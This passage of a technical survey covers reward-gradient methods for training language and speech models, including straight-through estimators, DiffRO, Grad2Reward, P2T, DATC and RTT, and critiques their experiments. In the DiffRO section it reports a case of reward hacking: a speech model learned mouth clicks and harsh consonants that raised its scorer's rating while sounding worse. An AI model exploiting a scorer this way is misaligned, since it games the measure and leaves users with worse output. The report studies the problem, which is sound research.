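Adding the same constant to every $v_b$ leaves this result unchanged. It is therefore possible to replace $v_b$ with the linearised reward,

$$R^{\text{lin}}_b=R+f_t\cdot(W_b-e_t),$$

which estimates the score the response would get with $b$ in place of the sampled token. The gradient on a candidate's logit is then its probability times the difference between its linearised reward and the average linearised reward.

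Now suppose that a developer could afford to score every candidate at position $t$, keeping the rest of the response fixed. The expected score would be $\sum_b p_bR_b$, and the same algebra gives its exact gradient:

$$g_j=p_j\Big(R_j-\sum_b p_bR_b\Big).$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for that position, averaged over all possible draws. The straight-through gradient has the same form, with linearised rewards in place of true ones. In terms of the policy's parameters,

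$$\hat\nabla_\theta R=\sum_t\sum_b p_{t,b}\Big(R^{\text{lin}}_{t,b}-\sum_c p_{t,c}R^{\text{lin}}_{t,c}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log p_{t,b}.$$

Backpropagating through the scorer is thus closer to REINFORCE than it looks. REINFORCE uses the true score but only for the sampled tokens, while the straight-through estimator approximates the advantage of every candidate token at every position in one backward pass. Hu and colleagues' derivation keeps the sampled response fixed, so it omits each token's influence on later tokens, which the full path above includes.

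### An example with three words

Suppose the instruction is to greet the user in capital letters. The policy is choosing between "HELLO", "hello" and "hi", and it samples "hi".

| Candidate | Probability | Linearised reward | Estimated gradient | True reward | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELLO | 0.2 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.16 |
| hello | 0.5 | −1 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.10 |
| hi | 0.3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | −0.06 |

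The average linearised reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0 = −0.1. The estimated gradient for "HELLO" is 0.2 × (2 + 0.1) = 0.42. The estimate for "hi" is 0.3 × (0 + 0.1) = 0.03, so the update raises the logit of a word that breaks the rule. The true average reward is 0.2 and the reward for "hi" is 0, so the exact gradient for "hi" is 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06.

The linearised reward is correct for "hi" because that is the sampled token, but it is too low for "hello". This pulls down the average and makes "hi" look better than average, so the sign is wrong.

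In 80% of draws, REINFORCE samples a lower-case word, so the score is 0 and, without a baseline, so is the gradient. In the other 20% it samples "HELLO", and the gradient is 0.8, −0.5 and −0.3 for the three words, five times too large. The average over many draws is correct, so REINFORCE is unbiased, but it has high variance. Sampling more responses reduces variance in either method, but it doesn't remove the bias of the straight-through estimator.

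### Where the bias comes from

The straight-through estimator was used for years as a rule of thumb before anyone showed in general what it approximates. In *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) proved that its average is a first-order approximation of the exact gradient. The exact gradient depends on differences in score between pairs of tokens. The estimator replaces each difference with the score's slope at one of the two tokens, multiplied by the distance between them.

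The approximation is exact when the scorer is linear, but neural networks are not linear. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed ReinMax, which averages the slopes at both tokens and is also exact for quadratic functions. However, *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes that ReinMax has much higher variance than the straight-through estimator.

A more basic difficulty is that the scorer's gradient may have little to do with its scores. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) that the exact gradient depends only on the scores of real tokens, while these estimators also depend on how the scorer behaves at points between real tokens. Two scorers can therefore give identical scores to all real text and still have different gradients.

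An accurate scorer doesn't necessarily have a useful gradient. For example, let $x$ be 1 if a response starts with "HELLO" and 0 if it doesn't. A scorer that computes $x$ and one that computes $x^2$ agree on every possible response. But if the response starts with "hi", then $x=0$, and the slope is 1 for the first scorer and 0 for the second. The first would train the policy to write "HELLO", while the second would give it no signal. Measuring the scorers' accuracy on real responses can't reveal this difference.

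### Choosing the temperature

Jang and colleagues explain that lowering the temperature makes relaxed tokens more like real ones, which reduces bias, but also makes their gradients vary more.

The three-token vocabulary shows why. The derivative of the weight on "A" with respect to its own logit is $\tilde y_A(1-\tilde y_A)/\tau$. With the noise above, "A" leads "a" by 0.2, and the derivative is 0.25 at a temperature of 1 and 1.05 at a temperature of 0.1. If the noise had given "A" a lead of 2 instead, the derivative at a temperature of 0.1 would have been about 0.00000002. At low temperatures, most draws produce almost no gradient, and the few in which the top two tokens nearly tie produce a large one.

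Developers usually start with a high temperature and lower it during training. With the straight-through estimator, the scorer always receives real tokens, so the temperature affects only the backward calculation. Liu and colleagues found that the version with Gumbel noise works best at temperatures of 1 or below, and the version without it at 1 or above. Their evidence came partly from small networks that model images of handwritten digits, so the best range for a language model could differ.

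### Why the two models must share a vocabulary

A relaxed token is a list of weights with no text attached, so the policy and the scorer must match each position in the list to the same token. If weight number 500 stands for "friendly" in the policy's vocabulary, row 500 of the scorer's embedding table must be the embedding of "friendly".

If the scorer receives a mixture of tokens, it must share a vocabulary with the policy, because a mixture of 52% "A" and 43% "a" can't be converted to text and split again into the scorer's tokens. With ordinary sampling, a program can do this conversion, so the vocabularies can differ. The straight-through estimator still needs a shared vocabulary, because its backward calculation passes through the mixture.

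The policy and scorer can have different embeddings and sizes. Hu and colleagues, for example, paired a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with an 8-billion-parameter scorer built on Qwen3. But to use a scorer from another model family, a developer must first retrain it on the policy's vocabulary or find an approximate mapping between the two vocabularies.

Memory is another constraint. For a response of 64 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, the relaxed tokens contain about two million weights. Nel reduces this to about 16,000 by keeping only the 256 most likely candidates at each position, but the other candidates then get no gradient from the score. If "HELLO" is only the 300th most likely way to begin a greeting, this method can't raise its logit directly, however much it would raise the score.

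Backpropagation also requires the intermediate results of both networks for every generated token, which takes up memory. Nel recomputes some of them instead of storing them and processes one response at a time on an 80-gigabyte processor. Policy gradients avoid much of this memory use because the policy can generate a response without storing intermediate results. A single pass over the finished text then supplies the probabilities for the update.

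### *GRADE*: a test on film reviews

*GRADE*, which Nel submitted in December 2025, compares this approach with policy gradients. The policy, Qwen3-4B, receives the first sentence or two of an IMDB film review and must continue it in a positive tone, in at most 64 tokens. The scorer is another copy of Qwen3-4B with a small classification layer, which Nel trained on 5,000 labelled reviews. It classified over 90% of held-out reviews correctly.

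Each method ran for 250 training steps, with 16 responses per step and a KL coefficient of 0.1. The prompts came from 10,000 reviews that weren't used to train the scorer, and the final test used another 25,000.

| Method | Test reward | Reported spread of gradients | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE with straight-through | 0.763 | 0.003 | about 10–12 |
| GRADE without straight-through | 0.590 | 68.44 | lower than with straight-through |
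| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 | near 0 |
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 0.510 | not reported | fell during training |

The straight-through version had by far the highest reward. Without the straight-through step, training was unstable. The size of the gradient sometimes exceeded 200, and the training reward stayed around 0.35.

Jang and colleagues had found the opposite when they modelled handwritten digits. In their test with categorical variables, plain Gumbel-softmax had an error of 101.5 and the straight-through version 107.8. The results probably differ because Jang's network receiving the mixtures was being trained at the same time and could adapt to them, while Nel's scorer was frozen and had learned only from real tokens.

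The comparison with policy gradients is harder to interpret because the same scorer supplied both the training and test rewards. The test reviews were new, but a policy that had learned to exploit a flaw in the scorer would still have scored well on them. Nel reports no ratings from people or from a second classifier.

The policies also moved very different distances from the starting model. REINFORCE reached 0.617 while hardly moving, and the experiment doesn't show what it would have scored at a KL divergence of 10. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others. It would be fairer to tune each method separately and compare rewards at equal KL divergence.

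The KL penalty could reverse the ranking. With a coefficient of 0.1, a divergence of 10 to 12 gives a penalty of 1.0 to 1.2, which is more than the whole reward of 0.763. REINFORCE would then be ahead on the objective that the methods were supposed to maximise. However, Nel reports that the loss of the straight-through version fell throughout training, which is hard to reconcile with such a large penalty. The reported divergence may be on a different scale from the one in the loss.

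Nel attributes the higher reward mainly to steadier gradients, whose spread is more than 14 times smaller than REINFORCE's. The paper calls this figure a variance in some places and a standard deviation in others. A small spread doesn't show that the gradients are accurate, because it doesn't measure bias. Halving every gradient would also halve the standard deviation without making the gradients more accurate.

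The straight-through policy scored higher on the test set than on the validation set (0.763 against 0.686). Timing is a simpler explanation for the gap than Nel's, which is good generalisation. Validation took place every 100 steps, so the last check came at step 200, while the policy was still improving, and the test came after step 250. The significance tests compare rewards from the last fifth of training and don't show how much results would vary across repeated training runs.

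The experiment also did not test low temperatures. Nel planned to lower the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training ended after 250 steps, when the temperature was still about 1.82. That is well above the range that Liu and colleagues recommend for this estimator.

Sentiment is also an unusually easy target for a linear approximation, because many words make a review more positive, each largely independently of the others. Whether a response meets a request for five to eight hiking trails, ordered from shortest to longest, depends on how its parts relate to each other. *GRADE* shows that a gradient can pass through sampled text and raise a classifier's score, but it doesn't show that the method helps a model follow instructions.

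### *DiffRO*: the same method for speech

The method has a longer record in text-to-speech. Many current systems use a language model to turn text into speech tokens, which represent short stretches of sound, and two further networks to turn those tokens into audio. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced differentiable reward optimisation (DiffRO), in which the scorer predicts the original text directly from the speech tokens. The reward is the log-probability the scorer gives to the correct words, and Gumbel-softmax carries the gradient back to the language model.

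Speech avoids the vocabulary problem because the researchers built the scorer to take the same speech tokens that the policy generates. The reward is also easy to interpret, because if a recogniser can't recover the text, the pronunciation is probably poor.

The researchers started from CosyVoice 2, a speech model with 0.5 billion parameters, and measured the share of words in the finished audio that speech recognisers got wrong. DiffRO reduced this error rate from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese and from 2.75% to 1.89% in English. They also compared DiffRO with DPO, starting from a version of the model fine-tuned on five speakers. In English, DPO reduced the error rate from 4.26% to 3.28%, and DiffRO reduced it to 2.57%. These results are stronger evidence than those of *GRADE*, because these recognisers were not used in training.

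One experiment comes close to instruction following. The prompt named an emotion, and the scorer rewarded speech tokens that expressed it. When the prompt named sadness, the share of Chinese clips that a classifier recognised as sad rose from 52% to 76%. For happiness, the share recognised as happy rose from 92% to 100%. But this classifier appears to be the same model that labelled the scorer's training data for emotion, so the test isn't independent.

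When the scorer rates an intermediate product, the final output can score differently. In another experiment, the researchers asked for low-quality audio, with a target of 2 on a five-point scale. The scorer rated the speech tokens at 2.20, but the finished audio scored 3.77, almost the same as before training. The networks that produce the audio had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the noise.

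Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared DiffRO directly with GRPO in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, again starting from CosyVoice 2.

| Training method | Word errors, Chinese (%) | Word errors, English (%) | Speaker similarity, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.28 | 6.07 | 77.6 |
| GRPO | 3.71 | 5.97 | 77.3 |
| DiffRO | 3.42 | 5.69 | 77.0 |
| Both, on all responses | 3.78 | 6.24 | 77.0 |
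| Both, with DiffRO only on better-than-average responses | 3.38 | 5.40 | 76.7 |

DiffRO reduced errors more than GRPO, though the voice became slightly less like the target speaker's. GRPO deteriorated rapidly after about 1,500 steps, while DiffRO remained stable. Simply adding the two made English results worse than no training. The researchers traced this to samples that repeated tokens or never stopped, for which the scorer's gradient was harmful. Applying DiffRO only to responses with a positive advantage solved the problem.

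The straight-through gradient estimates the effect of small changes around the sampled response, and small changes can't repair a response that is entirely broken. GRPO can still use such a response because it needs only the response's low score.

Developers have since used DiffRO in larger speech systems. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) includes it as a training stage with rewards for emotion and sound quality as well as pronunciation. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) adds it to GRPO and, like the experiment above, excludes responses that scored below average.

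DiffRO can also amplify a scorer's mistakes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, trained a model to express emotions and found that it learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised the score but sounded worse. Twenty listeners rated its speech as more expressive than a fine-tuned model's (3.65 against 3.52 out of 5) but less natural (3.61 against 3.72). The margins of error for naturalness overlap, so the decline is uncertain, but the clicks clearly show a policy exploiting its scorer. DiffRO's gradient, which the study describes as precise in direction and magnitude, is precise only for the relaxed calculation, not for the real tokens that people hear.

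### Has anyone tested this on instruction following?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of this method on an instruction-following benchmark such as IFEval. The evidence for training a policy this way comes from work on film reviews and speech.

The idea dates back to at least the 2010s, when researchers tried to train text generators against a second network that learned to tell generated text from real text, a set-up called a generative adversarial network (GAN). Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) noted in *MaskGAN* that Gumbel-softmax and similar approximations had not yet produced strong results with text GANs, and used policy gradients instead.

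Some recent work uses the scorer's gradient while a language model generates text, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses gradients from a reward model to influence the choice of tokens. In *∇-Reasoner*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) apply the straight-through estimator to maths problems. Before each token is chosen, the model drafts a complete answer, and the method adjusts the draft's logits by gradient descent to raise the score while keeping the text likely under the original model. The method then samples the next token from the adjusted logits.

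If this token differs from the one in the draft, the model writes a new answer from that point, and the method keeps the new token only if the new answer scores higher. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy gain of over 20% on a difficult maths benchmark, and results on a par with GRPO training. The check against the actual score can reject errors like the one for "hi" above. *GRADE* has no such check and applies the estimated gradient directly to the policy's parameters.

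## How can the scorer's gradient show which words deserve credit?

Training through sampled text replaces the policy gradient with an estimate that can point the wrong way. A more cautious approach keeps GRPO. The policy writes real text, the scorer rates it, and the advantage still determines whether the text becomes more or less likely. One backward pass through the frozen scorer then determines how much each token counts. In its simplest form, token $t$ of response $i$ receives

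$$\hat A_{i,t}=w_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,$$

where the weight $w_{i,t}$ comes from the scorer's gradient. Ordinary GRPO sets every weight to 1. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this equal credit follows from rewarding only the whole response.

The gradient at each token is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and there is more than one way to reduce it to a single number.

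### Splitting a judge's verdict among the tokens

In Grad2Reward, the method of Zhang and colleagues from February 2026, a judge reads the prompt $x$, the response $y$ and one criterion $c$, and outputs a verdict $z$, either "True" or "False". The method takes the gradient of the log-probability of that verdict with respect to each token's embedding $e_t$, multiplies it by the embedding itself, and turns the results into shares with a softmax:

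$$g_t=\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,y,c),\qquad b_t=g_t\cdot e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(b_k/\tau)}.$$

A response earns the criterion's points if the verdict is "True" and nothing otherwise. If $r(x,y)$ is that reward and $\alpha_t$ is token $t$'s share of it, the token gets $r_t=\alpha_t\,r(x,y)$. The shares add up to 1, so the token rewards add up to the reward for the response. With several criteria, the method repeats the calculation for each one and adds up the results.

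Suppose a three-token reply earns one point for friendliness and its tokens have $b_t$ values of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their rewards are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method credits each token with its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, because a token can affect only what comes after it. The three totals are 1, 0.33 and 0.09. Before the policy learns from them, the method subtracts the mean of all such totals in the group from each one and divides by their standard deviation.

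This last step can make the final tokens of a successful reply less likely, because the totals shrink towards the end of a response but the mean is the same at every position. If the only other reply in the group also has three tokens and earned nothing, the advantages in the successful reply are 2.11, 0.27 and −0.41, so the update would make its last token less likely although the reply did what the user asked. A separate baseline for each position would avoid this.

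Grad2Reward also computes gradients only for "True" verdicts. The earlier mortgage answer is pleasant except for "LOOK IT UP YOURSELF." If the judge returns "False" for friendliness, that criterion adds zero to every token, and nothing singles out the rude sentence. A rubric can avoid this with a criterion that subtracts points, such as "The response is dismissive". A "True" verdict on that criterion has a gradient, which can direct the penalty to the offending words.

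### Results on medical and academic questions

The judge in these experiments is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, a setup that Zhang and colleagues call self-judging. They argue that language models are often better at judging text than at writing it. With self-judging, the developer also has the judge's weights, and both models split text into the same tokens.

Grad2Reward tests its method on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and ResearchQA, a set of questions from 75 academic fields. Both include a rubric for each question. A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, graded 500 test responses for each dataset. The comparison includes RuscaRL, an earlier method that uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries during training.

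| Policy | Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RuscaRL | Grad2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | HealthBench | 32.2 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ResearchQA | 41.2 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HealthBench | 44.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ResearchQA | 59.9 | 63.2 | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HealthBench | 45.5 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ResearchQA | 63.3 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 |

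Grad2Reward beat GRPO by 3.2 to 5 points on HealthBench and by 0.4 to 3 points on ResearchQA. It also scored higher than GRPO in all six comparisons with a second grading model, from Mistral. On HealthBench and a second medical dataset, it reached GRPO's final score in a little over half the training steps. The scores come without margins of error, so the smallest gains may be noise.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with the stronger Qwen3-30B, the same policy's scores rose only slightly, from 44.5 to 45.9 on HealthBench and from 55.0 to 55.4 on ResearchQA. But a weak judge can still miss factual errors. They present one answer about malaria drugs as an example of accurate advice, but it describes chloroquine as ineffective against one of the two main malaria parasites and, a few lines later, as effective against most strains.

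The study tested whether the exact form of the credit matters by replacing $g_t\cdot e_t$ with the size of the gradient, measured in two ways. HealthBench scores fell from 44.5 to 38.7 and 38.0, but ResearchQA scores hardly changed (from 55.0 to 55.6 and 54.9). The study describes both variants as clear improvements on GRPO, but the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Against the GRPO scores in the table above, the variants are slightly worse on HealthBench and about two points better on ResearchQA. The gain on ResearchQA may therefore come from another part of the method, such as how it adds up later rewards, rather than from finding the right words.

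### What is a token's contribution measured against?

To claim that a word contributed to a verdict, one has to specify what would have been there instead. Zhang and colleagues justify their formula with a first-order Taylor expansion. If $F$ is the log-probability of the verdict, then

$$F(e_1,\dots,e_T)-F(0,\dots,0)\approx\sum_t g_t\cdot e_t.$$

$b_t$ estimates how much the log-probability would fall if zeros replaced the embedding of token $t$. The paper uses zero as the baseline for simplicity and notes that other baselines are possible.

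Zero is an arbitrary choice because it need not correspond to an empty or neutral word. If we added the same vector to every embedding and changed the judge's first layer to subtract it again, the judge's verdicts and gradients would stay the same for every text, but the products $g_t\cdot e_t$ would change. For example, two tokens with one-dimensional embeddings of 2 and 1 and gradients of 1 and 3 have scores of 2 and 3. Subtracting 2 from both embeddings changes the scores to 0 and −3, so the second token now has the lower score instead of the higher one.

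The linear approximation is least informative when the judge gives its verdict a probability near 1. For a yes-or-no verdict with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability contains the factor $1-p$, so gradients at $p=0.99$ are 50 times smaller than at $p=0.5$, other things being equal. The softmax then gives all tokens nearly the same share of credit unless the temperature is very low. For example, if an answer contains both "Great question!" and "Happy to help!", and either phrase is enough to produce the verdict, removing one changes almost nothing. Both phrases therefore get little credit, even though removing both would change the verdict.

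*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* addresses both problems with a method called process-to-token attribution (P2T). It defines the influence of token $i$ as the change in the score when a null token takes its place, and approximates this change with the gradient:

$$I_i=R(E)-R(E_{i\leftarrow\varnothing})\approx\nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing).$$

Here $E$ is the sequence of embeddings and $e_\varnothing$ is the embedding of the null token. Measuring the change exactly would require running the scorer separately for every token, while the approximation takes one forward and one backward pass. Adding a constant vector to all the embeddings no longer matters, because the constant cancels in the difference.

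For the null token, the researchers chose the padding token, which fills the empty positions in shorter texts when they are processed alongside longer ones. It isn't obviously neutral either, because models usually ignore padding during training and so learn little about what its embedding should mean. But the researchers tested alternatives by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems. They also tried integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points between the null token and the real one and so depend less on any single point.

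| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer only | 48.0 |
| With a score for each reasoning step added | 50.6 |
| P2T with padding token and integrated gradients | 53.8 |
| P2T with the average embedding as null token | 52.5 |
| P2T with zero embedding | 51.4 |
| P2T with end-of-sequence token | 50.3 |
| P2T with padding token and first-order approximation | 52.6 |

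Replacing the padding token with a zero embedding lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and using the first-order approximation instead of integrated gradients lowered it by 1.2. Both doubts about Grad2Reward therefore seem justified, at least in maths, although neither change eliminated the benefit. The 1.2-point drop is weak evidence because averaging over more sampling points should make the estimate more accurate, yet accuracy fell from 53.8% to 53.0% when a setting, apparently the number of sampling points, rose from three to five.

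P2T gives token $i$ the reward

$$R_i=R+\omega R\,\frac{\exp(I_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(I_j)},$$

where $R$ is the score of the reasoning step, $N$ is its number of tokens and $\omega$ is normally 0.6. The researchers state that these rewards add up to $R$, but they add up to $(N+\omega)R$. For a 100-token step with a score of 1, the total is 100.6, and the attribution decides how to divide only 0.6 of it. The rest is the step's score copied to every token. It is therefore surprising that token attribution improved accuracy by 3.2 points over step scores alone. The influence may be concentrated on very few tokens.

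P2T copies the step's score to every token to limit how much noisy gradient estimates can distort the reward. It then adds these token rewards to the GRPO advantage. A later version, from October 2026, recommends giving the token rewards less weight when the scorer is less reliable. All the tests involve maths, code or questions about images, so they don't show how P2T would work with soft constraints such as tone.

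### Matching credit to the policy's update

Grad2Reward and P2T estimate what would happen if a token were missing. GRPO, however, raises or lowers the probability of the sampled token rather than removing it, and the probabilities of all the alternatives move the other way. Making "hi" more likely helps if it mostly displaces "hello", but hurts if it mostly displaces "HELLO".

Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), which Hu and colleagues published in October 2026, takes the alternatives into account. Its credit is the inner product of two directions in the space of logits:

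$$d_t=g_t\cdot k_t,\qquad k_t=\text{onehot}(a_t)-p_t.$$

The direction $k_t$ is the change in logits that makes the sampled token $a_t$ more likely, with $p_t$ the policy's probabilities. In DATC, $g_t$ is the direction that raises the score, which comes from the straight-through estimator described above, divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the scores in the group (with a lower limit to avoid dividing by a tiny number). If $g_{t,b}$ is the entry of $g_t$ for candidate $b$ and $p_{t,b}$ is that candidate's probability, the product works out as

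$$d_t=g_{t,a_t}-\sum_b p_{t,b}\,g_{t,b}.$$

The credit is therefore the estimated gradient for the sampled token minus the average estimated gradient under the policy's probabilities.

In the three-word example, the estimated gradients are 0.42 for "HELLO", −0.45 for "hello" and 0.03 for "hi". With $\sigma=1$, their weighted average is −0.132, so the credit is −0.318 if the policy sampled "hello" and 0.552 if it sampled "HELLO".

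For "hi", the credit is 0.162, whereas the exact gradient would give −0.024. DATC therefore inherits the bias of the straight-through estimator, but the bias does less harm here because the credit affects only the weights:

$$w_t=T\,\frac{\exp(\hat A\,d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s=1}^{T}\exp(\hat A\,d_s/\tau)},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. Every weight is positive and their mean is 1. If a response containing "hi" scores below average, the update still makes "hi" less likely, and the mistaken credit only reduces the size of the change.

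Multiplying the credit by the advantage puts the most weight on the most useful updates, which reinforce the highest-credit tokens in above-average responses and suppress the lowest-credit tokens in below-average ones. Hu and colleagues show that these weights are the best compromise between increasing the predicted score and staying close to GRPO's equal weights, with the temperature $\tau$ setting the balance.

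In practice, they first rescale the credits within each response to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. They then use the lowest temperature of at least 1 that keeps every weight between $1/\lambda$ and $\lambda$. In the main experiments $\lambda$ is 4, so no token can count for more than four times its normal share or less than a quarter of it. Suppose a response has an advantage of 1 and four tokens with credits of 1.5, 0.1, −0.3 and −1.3. At a temperature of 1, the weights would be 2.72, 0.67, 0.45 and 0.17. The last is below the minimum of 0.25, so the temperature rises to about 1.24 and the weights become 2.41, 0.78, 0.56 and 0.25. Line breaks and the token that ends the response always keep a weight of 1.

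Some of the resulting weights are easy to interpret. When one user asked about the legacies of "the Greek Empire", an above-average response corrected this to "or more accurately, Ancient Greece", and the word "accurately" received a very high weight. In a below-average response that guessed the name of a search engine from insufficient clues, "Google" received a high weight and was therefore pushed down more strongly.

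The calculation uses the probabilities and scorer embeddings of all candidate tokens, so DATC, like training through the scorer, requires a shared vocabulary. The calculation added only 5.7% to 9.1% to the total processor time.

### Does DATC find the right tokens?

Hu and colleagues trained two model families on 2,000 general instructions, using Skywork preference models as scorers. They started from either a briefly fine-tuned base model or the developer's instruction-tuned version. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often GPT-4.1 picks the policy's answer over a reference answer.

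| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

DATC scored higher in every comparison, but the gains varied greatly. For Qwen3-14B-Instruct, the gains of 0.9 and 1.3 points were smaller than the standard deviations across DATC's three training runs (1.6 and 1.4). The largest gains were for Qwen3-14B-Base. DATC's answers were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training, so these gains don't come from longer answers, which judge models often prefer.

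Hu and colleagues used this base model to compare DATC with altered versions of itself and with two other methods, P2T and RED. RED (Li, 2025) assigns credit based on how the score changes as a response gets longer.

| Method, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 7.00 | 3.15 |
| GRPO | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| P2T | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED | 13.21 | 22.30 |
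| DATC, $\lambda=4$ | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC, $\lambda=2$ | 41.49 | 34.49 |
| DATC, $\lambda=8$ | 45.96 | 37.63 |
| DATC with shuffled weights | 32.62 | 26.99 |
| DATC without direction | 1.53 | 1.23 |

The most informative version randomly shuffles a response's usual weights among its tokens, so the weights are just as uneven but no longer match the words. The AlpacaEval score fell to 32.62, below GRPO's. Uneven weights are therefore harmful in themselves, and the benefit depends on giving them to the right tokens. The control isn't perfect, since shuffling can also change the size of the overall gradient and of the optimiser's steps, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) notes about its own version of the test.

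The version without direction multiplies the lengths of $g_t$ and $k_t$ and ignores the angle between them. Its score of 1.53 is lower than the policy's score before reinforcement learning. If the lengths were just uninformative, this version should have done about as well as the shuffled one, so they must have been misleading. One possible reason is that both lengths are small when the policy is nearly certain of a token. In below-average responses, this version would suppress those tokens the most, including many that any fluent sentence needs.

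People preferred DATC too. Seven evaluators each picked the best of four anonymous answers to 120 prompts, based on instruction following, correctness and clarity. DATC won 65% of the prompts, GRPO 16.7%, P2T 15% and RED 3.3%. This comparison is a useful check on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard ratings, which came from GPT-4.1 and could agree with the scorer where human readers would not.

Hu and colleagues also compared two predictions of DATC's gain for 100 batches of responses. One treats each token's logits separately, and the other is based on a real update, in which all tokens share the same parameters. The two had a correlation of about 0.6, and DATC beat GRPO in every batch. But both predictions use the same linearised reward, so the test can't show whether the true score rose.

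### Tests by other teams

Gradient-based credit has done worse when competing researchers have tested it. P2T's designers reported large gains in maths, but in the comparison above it only matched GRPO. Hu and colleagues applied P2T to a preference model that rates whole responses, not to a model that scores reasoning steps, which may explain some of the difference.

Grad2Reward fared similarly on competition maths in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained two Qwen3 base models ten times with each method. Grad2Reward solved fewer problems on the first attempt than GRPO in seven of eight comparisons, always by less than one percentage point. It also made each training step 43.7% slower, because it needs a backward pass through the judge for every criterion. Maths answers are either right or wrong, so a judge can provide less information here than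 it can with a medical rubric. Zheng and colleagues were also promoting their own method, which compares gradients with those of an expert's solution.

No independent team appears to have repeated the tests on HealthBench, or tested DATC at all, by December 2026.

### Would this help with constraints?

DATC's results measure general preference, not compliance with individual constraints. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure which answers a judge prefers overall, and MT-Bench, where DATC also beat GRPO, rates conversations out of 10. The difference matters because, in the checklist experiments, choosing training examples with a Skywork preference model raised scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but lowered them on FollowBench. Grad2Reward's benchmarks are closer to the problem because they use rubrics, but their criteria mostly concern the content of medical and academic answers, not length,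 format or tone.

DATC would also have trouble combining a learned scorer with code. In its experiments, responses of more than 1,024 tokens already lose points, which lowers their advantage, but a token count has no gradient and so can't affect the weights. If a friendly mortgage answer failed only because it had 70 words, code would give it a low reward while the gradient came from the friendliness classifier. DATC would then suppress the least friendly words most, although friendliness wasn't the problem. Grad2Reward avoids this mismatch by calculating shares for each criterion separately, but only for criteria that a model judges.

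## Can a model be trained to mark the words that meet or break an instruction?

Code that checks a constraint can't supply a gradient, but developers can train a separate model to find the words that met or broke the constraint. *Rubrics to Tokens*, from April 2026, describes one such method, called RTT.

### How the discriminator learns

RTT's token labeller, which the paper calls a discriminator, is a language model of 3 or 4 billion parameters with an extra layer that classifies each token. Its input is one constraint and a response, without the rest of the instruction, and it gives the token at position $t$ a relevance $p_t$ between 0 and 1. The loss is the same binary cross-entropy used for the constraint classifier described earlier, but averaged over the response's tokens.

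The discriminator has to recognise the relevant words in failed responses as well as successful ones, so the researchers created failed responses in two ways. For some, GPT-5.2 took a response that met a constraint and made the smallest edit that would break it, to teach the discriminator fine distinctions. For others, Qwen3-4B answered an instruction with one constraint removed, which produced the mistakes a model makes on its own. Including the successful responses, this gave 62,714 examples.

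A language model then labelled the tokens. It first classified the constraint as applying to the whole response or to particular parts. For a constraint on particular parts, it also classified whether something had to appear or be absent, and copied out the exact passages that met or broke the constraint. A program matched these passages to tokens. A response written with a constraint withheld may still meet it by chance, but this does little harm because the labels are based on the text, not on an assumption that the response fails.

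The paper doesn't report how often the discriminator marks the right tokens. The evidence that it works comes from the policies trained with it.

### From relevance to credit

Let $v_k$ be +1 if the response meets constraint $k$ and −1 if it breaks it. RTT multiplies this verdict by the relevance of each token and standardises the result within the response:

$$r_{k,t}=v_k\,p_{k,t},\qquad A_{k,t}=\frac{r_{k,t}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

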